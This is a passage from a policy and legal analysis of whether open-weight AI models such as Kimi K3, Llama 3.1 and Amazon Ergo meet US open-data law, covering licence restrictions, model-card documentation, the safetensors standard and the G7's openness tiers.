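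An older licence from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has no such threshold. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that uses it, has to display "Built with MiniMax AI" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. If they use the model to train another and release it, the new model's name has to begin with "MiniMax". Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 imposes the same two duties, with "Llama" in place of "MiniMax". A developer who used both models to train a third could not release it without breaching one of the licences, because its name could not begin with both words.

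These duties probably don't impede reuse in the 2009 sense, at least for someone who builds on a single model. A county could still publish a flood-warning service that displays a company's name. The duties fail a strict reading of the Act, as does any other condition on distribution. It is unclear whether they pass the tolerant reading, because *Open Licenses* lets a licence require a modified work to have a different name from the original, whereas Meta and MiniMax require it to keep part of the original name.

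ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, lists the K2 licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A company that approves every licence in that category without reading the text would miss the added display requirement.

### Limits on selling access

A year after K2, Moonshot dropped the words "modified MIT" and added a second limit. Under the Kimi K3 License, a company that sells others access to language models ("Model as a Service") must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together took in more than 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months.

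The clause counts the company's total revenue, including revenue that doesn't come from K3. It applies even if the company's hosting business doesn't offer K3, because the definition covers access to any language model. The company needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", not just for hosting.

Suppose a telephone company with annual revenue of 5 billion dollars also sells access to a small open model, which brings in 50,000 dollars a year. It wants to build K3 into a paid translation service. Read literally, the licence requires an agreement with Moonshot first, although nobody would be buying access to K3 itself. A telephone company of the same size without the hosting business would need no agreement, and would only have to display "Kimi K3" if the translation service passed the thresholds that applied to K2.

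Moonshot exempts use through its own products or certified partners, and internal use where neither the model nor its output reaches anyone outside the company using it. Passing on requests to a model that someone else hosts doesn't count as hosting. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* still calls the limit "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

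Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December as a "fully open-weights model", under a licence with a similar limit. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article on the licence, reports that hosting companies need their own contract with Amazon if their group's total revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in 12 months. A company that uses Ergo only for its own features, such as a support chat, doesn't need one.

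| | Kimi K3 | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies above 20 million dollars | Agreement before any commercial use | Contract before offering the model to others |
| Display of the model's name | Products with over 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | Not required |
| What must accompany copies | Copyright and permission notices | The licence |
| Rules on purposes | Users must obey the law | A separate policy on acceptable use |

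The Llama 3.1 licence sets a limit based on users instead of revenue. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

Other developers forbid commercial use without their approval, as MiniMax does for M2.7. Mistral does this for only some of its models, so users can't infer the terms from the developer's name. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the Mistral 3 family has the Apache 2.0 licence, while other Mistral models have a non-production licence, which bars commercial supply without a separate grant.

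All these limits fail the tolerant test in *Open Licenses*, because some users have to sign another licence and the terms depend on who the user is. The Act does not include "using" among the activities that an open licence must leave free, but Moonshot's limit on hosting also restricts copying. Moonshot grants the rights to copy, modify and distribute K3 "subject to the following conditions", one of which is the hosting clause, so a company that breaks that clause risks losing its permission to copy.

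The 2009 wording is more open to argument. Llama's cap affects only a handful of very large companies, so a defender of the licence could fairly say that it hardly impedes reuse by the public. That argument is much weaker for K3, because most of the public can use it only through a host, and a limit on hosts also affects their customers.

### Rules on purposes, outputs and places

Use policies are common in companies' own licences. Llama 3.1's policy forbids military use, among other things. KIberblick reports that Ergo's policy has the usual bans, such as those on fraud and attacks on other people's computers, and also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to the people who use the service when Ergo is used for decisions with serious consequences in credit, medicine, employment or law. A public hospital that built an advice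 service on Ergo would have to meet those conditions, however sensible, as terms of a company's licence.

Ergo's licence also forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data. This would hinder research on memorisation, such as the tests for song lyrics that mattered in the Munich case.

Some licences also restrict how a model's outputs may be used. IntuitionLabs reports that Meta's original Llama 2 licence banned using outputs to improve other AI models. Meta's later Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Tencent's Hunyuan licence has a restriction similar to Llama 2's. Ergo's licence has no rule on the subject, and NVIDIA (2026) disclaims ownership of outputs in its *Open Model Agreement*.

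Restrictions on a model's outputs have no close parallel in a dataset such as a table of schools. But an agency would plainly impede reuse if it published such a table and forbade readers to use the averages they calculated from it. A ban on using a model's outputs to train other models has much the same effect, because it blocks distillation, one of the main ways to build on a model without copying its weights.

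Tencent's Hunyuan licence also excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, so a researcher in Seoul has no permission to use the files even though they may be able to download them.

A ban on certain purposes or places doesn't meet the 2009 wording, since it stops some people from reusing the weights at all. Such bans also fail the test in *Open Licenses*, which forbids discrimination by field or person. The Act doesn't protect running a model, but a use policy still restricts copying if permission to copy depends on obeying the policy. To avoid this, a developer would have to grant the rights to copy and adapt unconditionally and put the use rules in a separate contract.

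| Type of term | Examples | 2009 wording | The Act, read strictly | *Open Licenses* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a notice | DeepSeek V4 (MIT), gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Pass | Fail, but probably tolerable | Pass |
| Display or adopt a name | Kimi K2, Llama 3.1, older MiniMax licence | Probably pass | Fail | Unclear |
| Sign an agreement above a size limit | Kimi K3, Ergo, Llama 3.1 | Fail for K3 and Ergo, arguable for Llama | Fail | Fail |
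| Get approval for commercial use | MiniMax M2.7, some Mistral models | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Obey a use policy | Llama 3.1, Ergo | Fail | Fail if the right to copy depends on it | Fail |
| Stay out of certain countries | Tencent Hunyuan | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These results also apply to an agency that builds on someone else's model. If a weather agency trains K3 further on its own forecasts, it can't release the new model under an open licence, because it can't give the public rights that Moonshot kept. The agency's own contribution may be free of copyright, but nobody can use it without K3's weights.

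### Downloads that require sign-up

A model with generous licence terms can still be awkward to obtain. To download Llama 3.1 from Meta's page on Hugging Face, users must log in, give their legal name, date of birth and organization, accept the licence and wait for approval.

OMB would count this as a restriction if an agency did it with public data. Its examples include registration requirements, access fees and usage limitations. A footnote adds digital rights management, unnecessary watermarks and "geo-blocking", which means refusing access from certain places. The aim is for anyone to get public data "at any time without providing personal identification". Listing geo-blocking suggests that "anyone" includes people abroad.

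These examples illustrate the Act's third condition for an open Government data asset, that no restrictions impede its use or reuse. This condition is separate from the definition of an open licence, so a model released under the MIT-0 licence but available only through a sign-up form could meet that definition and still fail the condition.

A sign-up form is easier to fix than a restrictive licence because the form affects only one website, while the licence covers the weights wherever they are hosted. Meta's licence lets people redistribute Llama if they include the agreement and notices, so an agency could put a copy on its own site without a form. Tencent's licence excludes South Korea, so users there would have no permission to use the weights even if every website let them download the files without identifying themselves.

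OMB lets agencies limit how fast people can request data through an API, to protect it from attacks that flood it with traffic, but says they shouldn't use such limits against harmless activities like archiving. By analogy, an agency could reasonably slow down repeated downloads of a 1.56-terabyte model. Asking for a date of birth would be much harder to justify, since it does nothing to protect the server.

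### The exception for intellectual property

The same condition in the Act has an exception for intellectual property rights, including copyright and patents. On a broad reading, the exception would cover every clause in the table, because owners exercise copyright through licences.

That reading allows too many restrictions. A better test is whether the restriction would exist if the owner had published the weights without a licence. Assuming that copyright protects the weights, nobody could then copy, adapt or distribute them without permission. When Mistral withholds permission to distribute copies commercially, it keeps a restriction that would exist anyway, so the exception covers it. The exception does not cover a duty to display "Built with Llama", which would not exist without the licence. The same is true of a ban on training other models with the outputs, because the developer usually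 has no copyright in them.

Copyright owners can make permission to copy depend on duties in the licence. In Jacobsen v. Katzer, a 2008 case about free software for model trains, a US appeals court held that a person who broke the conditions of an open source licence could be liable for copyright infringement, not just for breach of contract. Two years later, in MDY v. Blizzard, another appeals court limited this principle. It held that World of Warcraft players who used a forbidden program to play automatically had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban on such programs had too little to do with copying.

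A ban on medical or military use looks more like the rule against automatic play than like a condition on distributing code. On that view, the exception covers notice duties and many limits on distribution, but not most use policies. K3's hosting clause falls between a distribution limit and a use policy. Putting the weights on a server involves copying, but Moonshot's main concern is what the company sells. OMB lists "usage limitations" among its examples, which is consistent with the narrower reading but doesn't prove it, because OMB doesn't explain which limits come from intellectual property.

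The answer will make little practical difference to many agencies, because the exception appears only in the definition of an open Government data asset and not in the open licence requirement. OMB tells agencies to consider each requirement separately. The weather agency could therefore argue that its contractor's ban on commercial copying is an intellectual property right and is allowed under the definition, but the ban would still fail the open licence requirement. The agency would have to rely on OMB's exemption for data that it can't practicably offer under an open licence. It would list the contractor as owner in its inventory and, as far as practicable, record any restrictions on use.

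### If copyright does not protect weights

These restrictions assume that someone owns a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful in the United States. In Feist v. Rural, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright protects original expression and not the effort of gathering facts. In 2025, an appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The training process set the values of DeepSeek's weights, and no engineer chose any of them individually.

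The best argument for copyright protection of model weights is that people make creative choices before training starts, when they select the data, design the model and decide how to reward it. Like weights, a compiled program is the output of an automatic process, and copyright protects it because people wrote the source code.

The comparison between model weights and compiled code is not very convincing. A compiler translates the programmer's text into another form, so the programmer's expression remains. An engineer's choice of training data affects the weights, but no one could point to where the weights express that choice. The river agency also chose which ten years of rainfall to use, and it would be odd if that choice made its two numbers a work of authorship. The argument for authorship is stronger for other files in the folder, such as the deployment code and the model card.

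Rights other than copyright might apply to weights. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* lists database rights and trade secrets. Trade secret protection ends on publication, so it can't cover weights that anyone may download. The EU's special database right covers only collections of independent items that people can access individually. Weights fit that description badly, since a single weight means almost nothing without the rest.

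If no copyright exists in the model, the Act's exception does not apply. The licence's clauses are then only contractual promises, and any that impede reuse cause the model to fail the third condition. These include a ban on commercial copying, which the exception would cover if copyright existed.

Many people could use model weights more freely if copyright didn't protect them, because a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Suppose one researcher accepts a developer's licence, downloads the weights and uploads them without the terms to another site, where a second researcher finds them. If copyright protects the weights, the second researcher needs the owner's permission to copy them. If it doesn't, the first researcher may have broken a contract, but the second probably has no obligation to the developer.

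NVIDIA tries to close this gap by stating that anyone who uses any part of a model agrees to the licence. The clause also lists reproducing, distributing, performing and displaying, which are all rights under copyright law, but use is not. Without copyright, the clause therefore depends on a court accepting that a person can agree to terms simply by running a file, which is hard to believe if the person never saw the terms.

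An agency could not call model weights open just because it is uncertain whether their owner has any rights in them. An open licence is "a legal guarantee", and a good argument that the owner has no rights does not provide one. Weights that federal employees make themselves are different, because OMB lets agencies satisfy the licence requirement by recording that data are in the public domain, or by using a tool such as CC0, with which an owner gives up all rights.

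Developers who want to remove the doubt can also use a licence written for models. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argues that MIT and Apache 2.0 were not designed for models and that many of the special licences for weights exclude some users or uses. OpenMDW is a single permissive licence that covers code, data, documentation and weights. Anyone who redistributes a model must still keep the agreement and notices, so OpenMDW fails the strict test for the same reason as MIT. Amazon helped develop OpenMDW with Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but released Ergo under its own licence.

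### Why developers restrict use

The usual argument for use policies is that a developer can't take back weights it has released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that people can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, with little cost or effort. A company that runs a closed model can suspend a user who asks for help with an attack on a power grid. Once the weights are public, a licence is one of the few ways the developer can still object to such use.

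SIL International, which works on minority languages, wrote a licence for models of indigenous languages that bars commercial use because it wanted to publish the models without exposing the communities that speak those languages to harm. An open licence would give those communities no say in what a company did with a model of their language. If the models would otherwise not be released, the restriction makes more knowledge available.

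Asian Development Bank officials also warn, in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), that requiring full openness of weights and training data may increase the risk of misuse. This is a better argument for withholding weights or data that could do serious harm than for publishing them under a restrictive licence, which the most dangerous users will ignore. OMB similarly doesn't require agencies to publish data that would endanger national security, privacy or information security, but any data they do publish should be open to everyone.

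Limits on hosting have a commercial purpose. Suppose a developer spends 300 million dollars on training and earns one dollar above its running costs on every million tokens it sells. It has to sell 300 trillion tokens to recover the money. A host that downloads the weights has no training costs to recover, so it can charge the same price and keep that dollar as profit from the first sale onward. If the host has to sign an agreement, the developer can ask for a share. Without that prospect, some developers might not publish their weights.

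The argument doesn't apply to a model that taxpayers have already paid for, and the Act requires open data to be free of charge. It is also weaker for Amazon than for Moonshot, because Amazon is one of the largest hosts. Ergo's limit lets Amazon decide which large competitors may sell a model it also sells through its cloud service, Bedrock. When Amazon announced Ergo, it wrote that open weights put customers "in control of their AI". That is true for customers who run the model themselves, but those who rely on a host have fewer to choose from than they would under Apache 2.0.

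### What happens to the terms after release

Use policies seem to have little effect on people who are determined to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues write that licence terms are often of limited enforceability and give the example of Llama, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. More recently, KIberblick reported on 2 December, one day after the release of Ergo, that versions without the model's safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face, against the terms of the licence.

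Commercial terms probably work better, because a large company has a reputation and assets to lose. In March 2026, after reports that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through the host Fireworks AI, in an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced on Willison's blog). The case shows that companies sometimes make agreements for models whose weights they could simply download, although one friendly case can't show how often companies comply.

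Developers can also drop a model's licence terms without meaning to. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models into the applications that used them. In 35.5% of these model-to-application steps, the application had a permissive licence that omitted the model's restrictive clauses. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a program that only calls a model can have a different licence from the model. But a person who read only the application's licence would not know about the restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a similar loss of restrictions among models adapted from other models, often in violation of the original terms.

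Even the simplest copyright notice can contain an error. The MIT licence in one copy of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, named DeepSeek as the copyright owner until linzhao-amd corrected it in *Update LICENSE*. Anyone who had passed on that copy with its notice intact, as the licence requires, would have credited the wrong company.

Hosts sometimes add their own restrictions. Databricks offers Moonshot's models but forbids customers to use the models or their outputs to build competing products or AI systems. Moonshot's K3 licence has no such rule, so a customer could download the weights and do what Databricks prohibits. An agency should therefore read both the licence in the developer's original folder and the terms of the host or copy it plans to use.

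## Documentation and the open-standard requirement

Unlike the 2009 definition of an open format, later US rules cover documentation and standards. Almost any released model comes with enough information for an agency to fill in the federal form, because the form omits most of what developers keep private. The open-standard requirement is harder to judge, because weights in safetensors meet it only if the Linux Foundation, which has overseen the format since April 2026, counts as a standards organization.

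### What an agency has to record

The documentation rule comes from the U.S. Code's *Data inventory and Federal data catalogue*, which requires every agency to keep an inventory of its data assets. Each entry must give the asset's title, owner and location, any restriction on its use, and a description "including all variable names and definitions". Confidential data also need an entry, but the agency can remove sensitive details before publishing it. The definition of an open format includes none of these requirements, so poor documentation does not make a format closed.

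The agency, not the developer, writes the inventory entry for a downloaded model. An official has 90 days to add the model and has to take the information from the model card, the licence and the model files. If the developer left something out, the official may have to leave that item blank. Congress allowed for this by asking for these details only "to the maximum extent practicable".

OMB's version of the form has no separate item for the data's accuracy, collection method or unsuitable uses. An agency can include these in the description but doesn't have to. The 2013 policy, which is no longer in force, called for more under its "Described" principle.

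OMB still requires a statement of limits in one case, when an agency deliberately makes published data less accurate to protect people's privacy, for example by adding random noise. The agency must also describe the method and tell users how they can get access to the unaltered data. Quantisation also makes numbers less accurate, but not to protect privacy, so this rule doesn't cover it. An agency that published a 4-bit copy of a model would do well to follow the rule anyway and state the loss in accuracy.

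### Granite 3.3 and Qwen 3 on the federal form

Suppose an agency downloads IBM's Granite 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 and has to enter both in its inventory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score any developer has received on the index. Alibaba discloses much less, especially about training data and risks.

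| Item on the form | Granite 3.3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A language model, with details of its design, training data, computing and cost | A language model, with details of its design and the quantity of its training data |
| Owner | IBM | Alibaba |
| Restrictions on use | The conditions of Apache 2.0 | The conditions of Apache 2.0, and perhaps a separate usage policy |
| Names of variables | The names of the arrays | The names of the arrays |
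| Definitions of variables | What each array does, but not what any weight means | What each array does, but not what any weight means |

The two entries are nearly the same, although the developers' scores on the index are far apart. IBM earned every point for its training data, computing, methods and costs. Alibaba disclosed the quantity of its training data, which earned it one of five points for training data properties, and it earned none of the five for risks. The form has no items for most of this information, so an agency could complete it for Qwen 3 and still know little about how Alibaba made the model.

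IBM's lead also partly reflects how the researchers gathered information. IBM answered their questions in a report. Alibaba didn't submit one, so the researchers searched its public documents with help from an AI agent. An official who reads only Granite's download page may therefore find less information than IBM's score suggests.

A model's documentation may omit usage restrictions that its developer has announced elsewhere. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that Alibaba has announced a usage policy for Qwen but does not refer to it in the model cards or licences. An official who read all of the model's files would therefore record only "Apache 2.0". A careful official would also mention the policy, although the entry may be legally correct without it. Apache 2.0 gives people broad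 rights to use the work without requiring them to accept any other terms, and Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate policy.

A program can fill in the variable names from the headers of the weights files, and an agency can define each array by its role.

A definition of each array is as much as anyone can practicably provide, and it is arguably all the law requires, since nobody defines every cell of a table either. The education department defines "pupils" once, and the definition covers every school. An array's definition is much less informative, though, because the numbers in the "pupils" column all measure the same thing, while two numbers in the same column of a model's array may have unrelated functions. Not even the developer knows what each one does.

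An agency would help users more by defining the model's inputs and outputs. For a flood-forecasting model, these might be rainfall in centimetres per day and river level in metres. A user who enters rainfall in inches will get a bad forecast however well the agency has described the arrays. The weights file contains no rainfall figures, so these are not strictly variables "in the data asset", as OMB puts it, but they still belong in the description. A language model needs less of this, since its inputs and outputs are tokens and the tokenizer already lists them.

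### What model cards disclose and omit

Chae and colleagues found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. An explicit licence was present for 85.0%, safety fields for 75.2% and an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2%.

The safety figure probably makes the cards look more informative than they are. The researchers searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can contain a keyword without giving the reader useful information. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not describe how anyone had tested it or what made it fail. A model's download count had almost no statistical relationship with the number of keywords in its card. Cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another, so habits within a company seem to matter more than demand from users.

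Less popular models have thinner documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to turn the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models into standard machine-readable records. All the models had more than 100 downloads. These shares of the records contained each item:

| Item | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
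| Training or reference data sets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description that was more than a placeholder | 0.2% |

The last figure is hard to believe as a description of what model cards contain. The program also found no intended uses in any of the records, although *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) identified intended use as a recurring topic in model cards. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it studied covered the model's architecture, test results and computing requirements. The program probably could not extract much of what developers had written in ordinary prose, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its methods may have affected the results.

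Even so, the low figures matter to an agency, because OMB wants inventories in a standard machine-readable form. If software cannot extract the description from a model card, an official has to read the card and write the entry. People may also leave a standard form incomplete. Every record had all the fields needed to identify the file as a valid record, but the fields about the model itself scored an average of 19.5%.

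Estimates of how many developers name their training data depend heavily on which models researchers include. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models, many of them hardly used, declared a training data set in their metadata. The 39.4% figure covers models with more downloads. Neither figure measures public access to the data, since a developer can name a data set without releasing it.

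The same audit found no licence file for 93.4% of a sample of 6,664 models. Most developers who state a licence seem to put only a label on the model's page, without the licence text. An agency can copy the label into its inventory, but the label is not enough to redistribute the model under MIT or Apache 2.0, since both licences require the text to be included.

### Which omissions matter to users

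The river agency's model, which predicts the river's level from rainfall, illustrates why users need to know the range of the training data. With only the model's two numbers, they can calculate that 60 centimetres of rain would bring the river to 3.6 metres. But if the heaviest rain in the agency's records was 30 centimetres, that forecast is little more than a guess. Users could learn this from one sentence about the range of the data, without seeing the ten years of records.

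People can also run much larger models, such as DeepSeek's V4, and train them further on new material without the original training data. A farmer choosing a flood model does need to know whether the training images included rivers like the local one, and a court choosing a translation model needs to know which languages the developer trained it on, but both can learn this from a good summary of the training data.

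None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. If a model was trained on the questions in a medical exam, its score is weak evidence of how it will answer a new patient. Users can't determine the overlap from the weights, so they have to trust the score or test the model on unpublished questions.

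Developers also rarely disclose whether they trained a model on another model's output. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage" and worry that users can't tell where a model's behaviors come from, such as its way of refusing requests. The lack of disclosure can also create a legal problem, because a company that adapts a model without knowing it was trained on Llama's output could break Meta's rule on names.

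According to Michaelov and colleagues, researchers can use weights alone to test a model, compare it with others and study its behaviour. They can also read the probability the model gives to each possible answer. This would matter in medical diagnosis, for example, where doctors need to know the model's confidence in its top answer. Research on why a model behaves as it does sometimes requires more than the weights. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned a false claim from one website has to look at the training data, and may need the training code to repeat the training without that website.

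| What the developer withholds | Running the model | Deciding whether it suits a task | Explaining or rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not needed | A summary is usually enough | Needed to rebuild, sometimes to explain |
| Training code | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to rebuild, sometimes to explain |
| Overlap with tests | Not needed | Needed, if the user relies on the scores | Useful |
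| Other models used in training | Not needed | Sometimes needed | Needed |

Rebuilding a model is expensive even when its developer discloses everything. IBM told Wan and colleagues that a Granite model with 8 billion weights cost about 10 million dollars: 4 million for processing data, 2 million for finding good training settings, 2 million for the main training run, and 2 million for later training and experiments. A team with IBM's processed data and settings could skip the first two items but would still have to spend up to 4 million dollars. Few organizations could afford to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3, but others could still search the training data for errors, private information or copyrighted books, which costs far less.

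For a model that an agency trained itself, the federal rules fill part of the gap. The training data may also be a data asset with its own entry in the inventory, even if it is confidential. A person who finds the model in the Federal Data Catalog could then learn that the agency holds, say, twenty years of river records, and ask for them. The Act does not require private developers to list their training data.

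### Why so much training data stays private

Users increasingly choose models whose training data are unavailable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, with human annotators checking the details of the most popular models. Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

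This may have happened more because people began downloading different models than because developers changed their views on documentation. In the early years, the popular models were small, averaging 217 million weights, and many sorted or compared texts instead of writing them. The large commercial models that replaced them cost far more to make, and their developers have more to lose by explaining how they made them.

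Wan and colleagues cite lawsuits and competition as reasons for the secrecy. A company that lists the books in its training data gives authors evidence for a copyright case against it, and a rival could copy a good recipe for data. Both pressures are real, but a company can still disclose its data sources, as IBM did. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers may insist on knowing where a model's data came from. The three highest-scoring companies in the index all have such customers.

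Publishing a model's weights does not make a company more open about other aspects of the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the index and averaged 30 points, compared with about 41 for all 13 companies, most of which kept their weights private.

That overall average was 58 in 2024. The drop in the score exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made the test harder. They replaced or changed all but 9 of the 100 indicators, and half as many companies sent in their own reports as in 2024. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used. It stopped doing so in 2025, although it was still one of the top scorers.

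### Whether safetensors has a standards organization

The Act requires public data assets to follow an open standard that a standards organization maintains.

Safetensors easily meets the first half of OMB's requirement, that the public can freely access, use and share an open standard. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open source projects, lists safetensors under Apache 2.0, and anyone can read the format's description online, copy it and write software based on it.

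Until April 2026, the format clearly failed the second half of the requirement because one company, Hugging Face, ran the project. On 8 April, Hugging Face handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. Hugging Face's two lead developers stayed on the project's steering committee. The project now has written rules for making decisions and for how anyone in the community can become a maintainer, and one company can no longer change those rules by itself.

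The Linux Foundation arguably counts as a standards organization under the Act. Congress did not define the term, and OMB added only that it includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a government agency, so the term can't be limited to associations whose members vote on standards. In *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the Linux Foundation calls itself the leading home for collaboration on open source software, hardware, "standards, and data." It also maintains the description of safetensors, which is the role the Act gives a standards organization. It would probably also have counted as an open industry organization under Minnesota's 2007 bill.

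The case against counting the PyTorch Foundation as a standards organization is that it exists to support software. In the same announcement, it describes itself as a hub for open source AI projects, and an executive calls safetensors a "de facto standard", which means that the format is widely used, not that any body has formally adopted it. OMB's other examples of standards organizations are the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and bodies like ISO, which publish numbered editions after formal review. The safetensors project changes its format through ordinary software updates, so an agency that wanted to require a particular edition of the format in a contract could cite only a version of the software.

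Under the ordinary meaning of "standards organization", the case against counting the PyTorch Foundation as one is slightly stronger than the case for it, but the Linux Foundation as a whole has a reasonable claim. Because the Linux Foundation governs the project, an agency could defensibly name it as the standards organization. The agency's position would be stronger if the project published a fixed, numbered specification.

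An agency could also argue that a safetensors file already rests on a formal standard, because its header is in JSON, which OMB itself identifies with an ISO standard. But that standard covers only the header, a tiny part of the file, and the rules for arranging the rest come from safetensors.

A strict reading would also cast doubt on ordinary tables in CSV, which OMB recommends, because Shafranovich's rules for the format are only an attempt at a common definition. OMB presumably doesn't believe that every public CSV file breaks the law. It tells agencies to use formal standards "whenever practicable", and to note in the inventory any public data asset for which one of the Act's conditions is not appropriate. An agency that doubted the status of safetensors could publish the weights and add such a note.

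### The ISO standard for neural networks

A formal standard for storing weights exists. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published the second edition of their Neural Network Coding standard in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It specifies a compressed form for a model's weights and how to decode them. The committee responsible also works on picture and sound formats, and the standard's title limits it to networks that describe and analyse multimedia.

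No major open-weight release appears to use the ISO standard. DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K3 both come in safetensors, and people who convert models for home computers mostly choose GGUF. Speed is probably one reason, since a program can load numbers from a safetensors file straight into memory but has to decode the ISO version first. Developers can also already shrink models through quantisation. The standard could still be useful for distribution, because better compression would help with very large downloads.

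ISO/IEC is undoubtedly a standards organization, but it is doubtful whether its standard is open. The 95-page document costs 255 euros at one retailer, and ISO/IEC (2025) charges another 135 Swiss francs for a companion volume on testing and reference software. An agency can easily afford both, and "freely available" might mean available to everyone rather than free of charge. The restrictions on sharing are a bigger problem, because ISO/IEC reserves all rights and forbids people to reproduce the text unless they need to do so to implement the standard. A developer could therefore use the document to build software but could not post a copy online for others.

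Safetensors is therefore as open as OMB's definition requires, but it's unclear whether its maintainer counts as a standards organization. The ISO standard does come from a standards organization, but ISO's restrictions on copying make it less open than the definition requires. OMB can't have meant to reject everything that ISO sells, because it names ISO as an example and cites an ISO standard for the inventories. If officials overlook ISO's restrictions, it would be odd for them to apply the strictest definition of a standards organization to safetensors.

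The ISO standard is at least still under development, as ISO/IEC registered work on a new edition on 24 July 2026. If a developer adopted it for a large release, it would be clear who maintains the standard.

### Standards for the container and for the architecture

Both safetensors and the ISO standard cover only the container, meaning how a file stores the numbers. Neither specifies the architecture, meaning which arrays a model has and what a program must do with them. ISO/IEC describes its standard as complementing existing formats that record a network's structure.

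The difference explains why llama.cpp could open a copy of Kimi K3 but could not run it. Even if every developer used the same container, people would still have to write new code for each new architecture.

Tables have the same two layers. CSV covers only the container, so a separate standard would have to specify whether agencies write "Alaska" or "AK".

For models, the second layer is mostly convention. Many developers follow Llama's design and array names, but no standards organization maintains them, and a developer can depart from them at any time. ONNX comes closer to a standard for architectures because its files describe a model's calculations using operations with published definitions. However, new designs can be hard to convert to ONNX.

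OMB requires the "structure" of a data asset to follow an open standard, and adds that standards may apply to the data fields or to the metadata. That wording could cover a model's container, its architecture or even its inventory entry, which already follows a W3C vocabulary. But a standard for the inventory entry can't be enough, because every data asset in the inventory would then pass automatically and Congress would have had no reason to include the condition.

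The most natural reading of the open-standard requirement is that a standard for the container is enough, since that is how OMB treats tables. A public CSV file can meet the requirement even if its columns have unusual names. On that reading, a model with a completely new architecture can also meet it if the weights are in a suitable container, even if nobody outside the company that built the model can run it. Requiring a standard architecture would prevent this, but it would also stop an agency from publishing a model with a better design until a committee had approved it. The agency can more easily help others run its model by releasing the deployment code and a written description of the design.

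## Definitions written for open AI models

Definitions written for AI models share one requirement with open-format definitions, the freedom to reuse what is published, but very few have a rule about file formats. Most require the code that runs the model instead of platform independence. The stricter ones also require the training code and training data, which no open-format definition covers.

Only the EU's definition has legal force, and it applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. A US agency that releases a model doesn't have to follow any of these definitions, though it may want to use their labels.

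### The G7's four tiers

On 29 May 2026 in Paris, the G7's digital ministers approved a "Vision" on AI openness. The G7 (2026) calls it a non-binding reference and encourages members to use its four tiers when describing AI. In every tier, the developer releases the weights and deployment code free of charge.

| Tier | Licence | Training code | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full | OLMo |
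| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Pythia |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | DeepSeek V4 |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required | Kimi K3 |

The ministers named no models, so the examples are a matter of judgement, though the lower two levels are easy to illustrate. DeepSeek released V4 with code for running it under the MIT licence, and Moonshot limits which hosting companies may use K3.

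The upper two tiers are less certain. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, an analyst firm's commentary, names OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, as models that come with their data, code and weights. But EleutherAI trained Pythia on a collection that included many thousands of pirated books. The site hosting those books removed them in 2023 after a copyright complaint, so it is doubtful that anyone can legally share the full collection. EleutherAI did publish a detailed description of it, which the second tier requires for data that a developer can't share.

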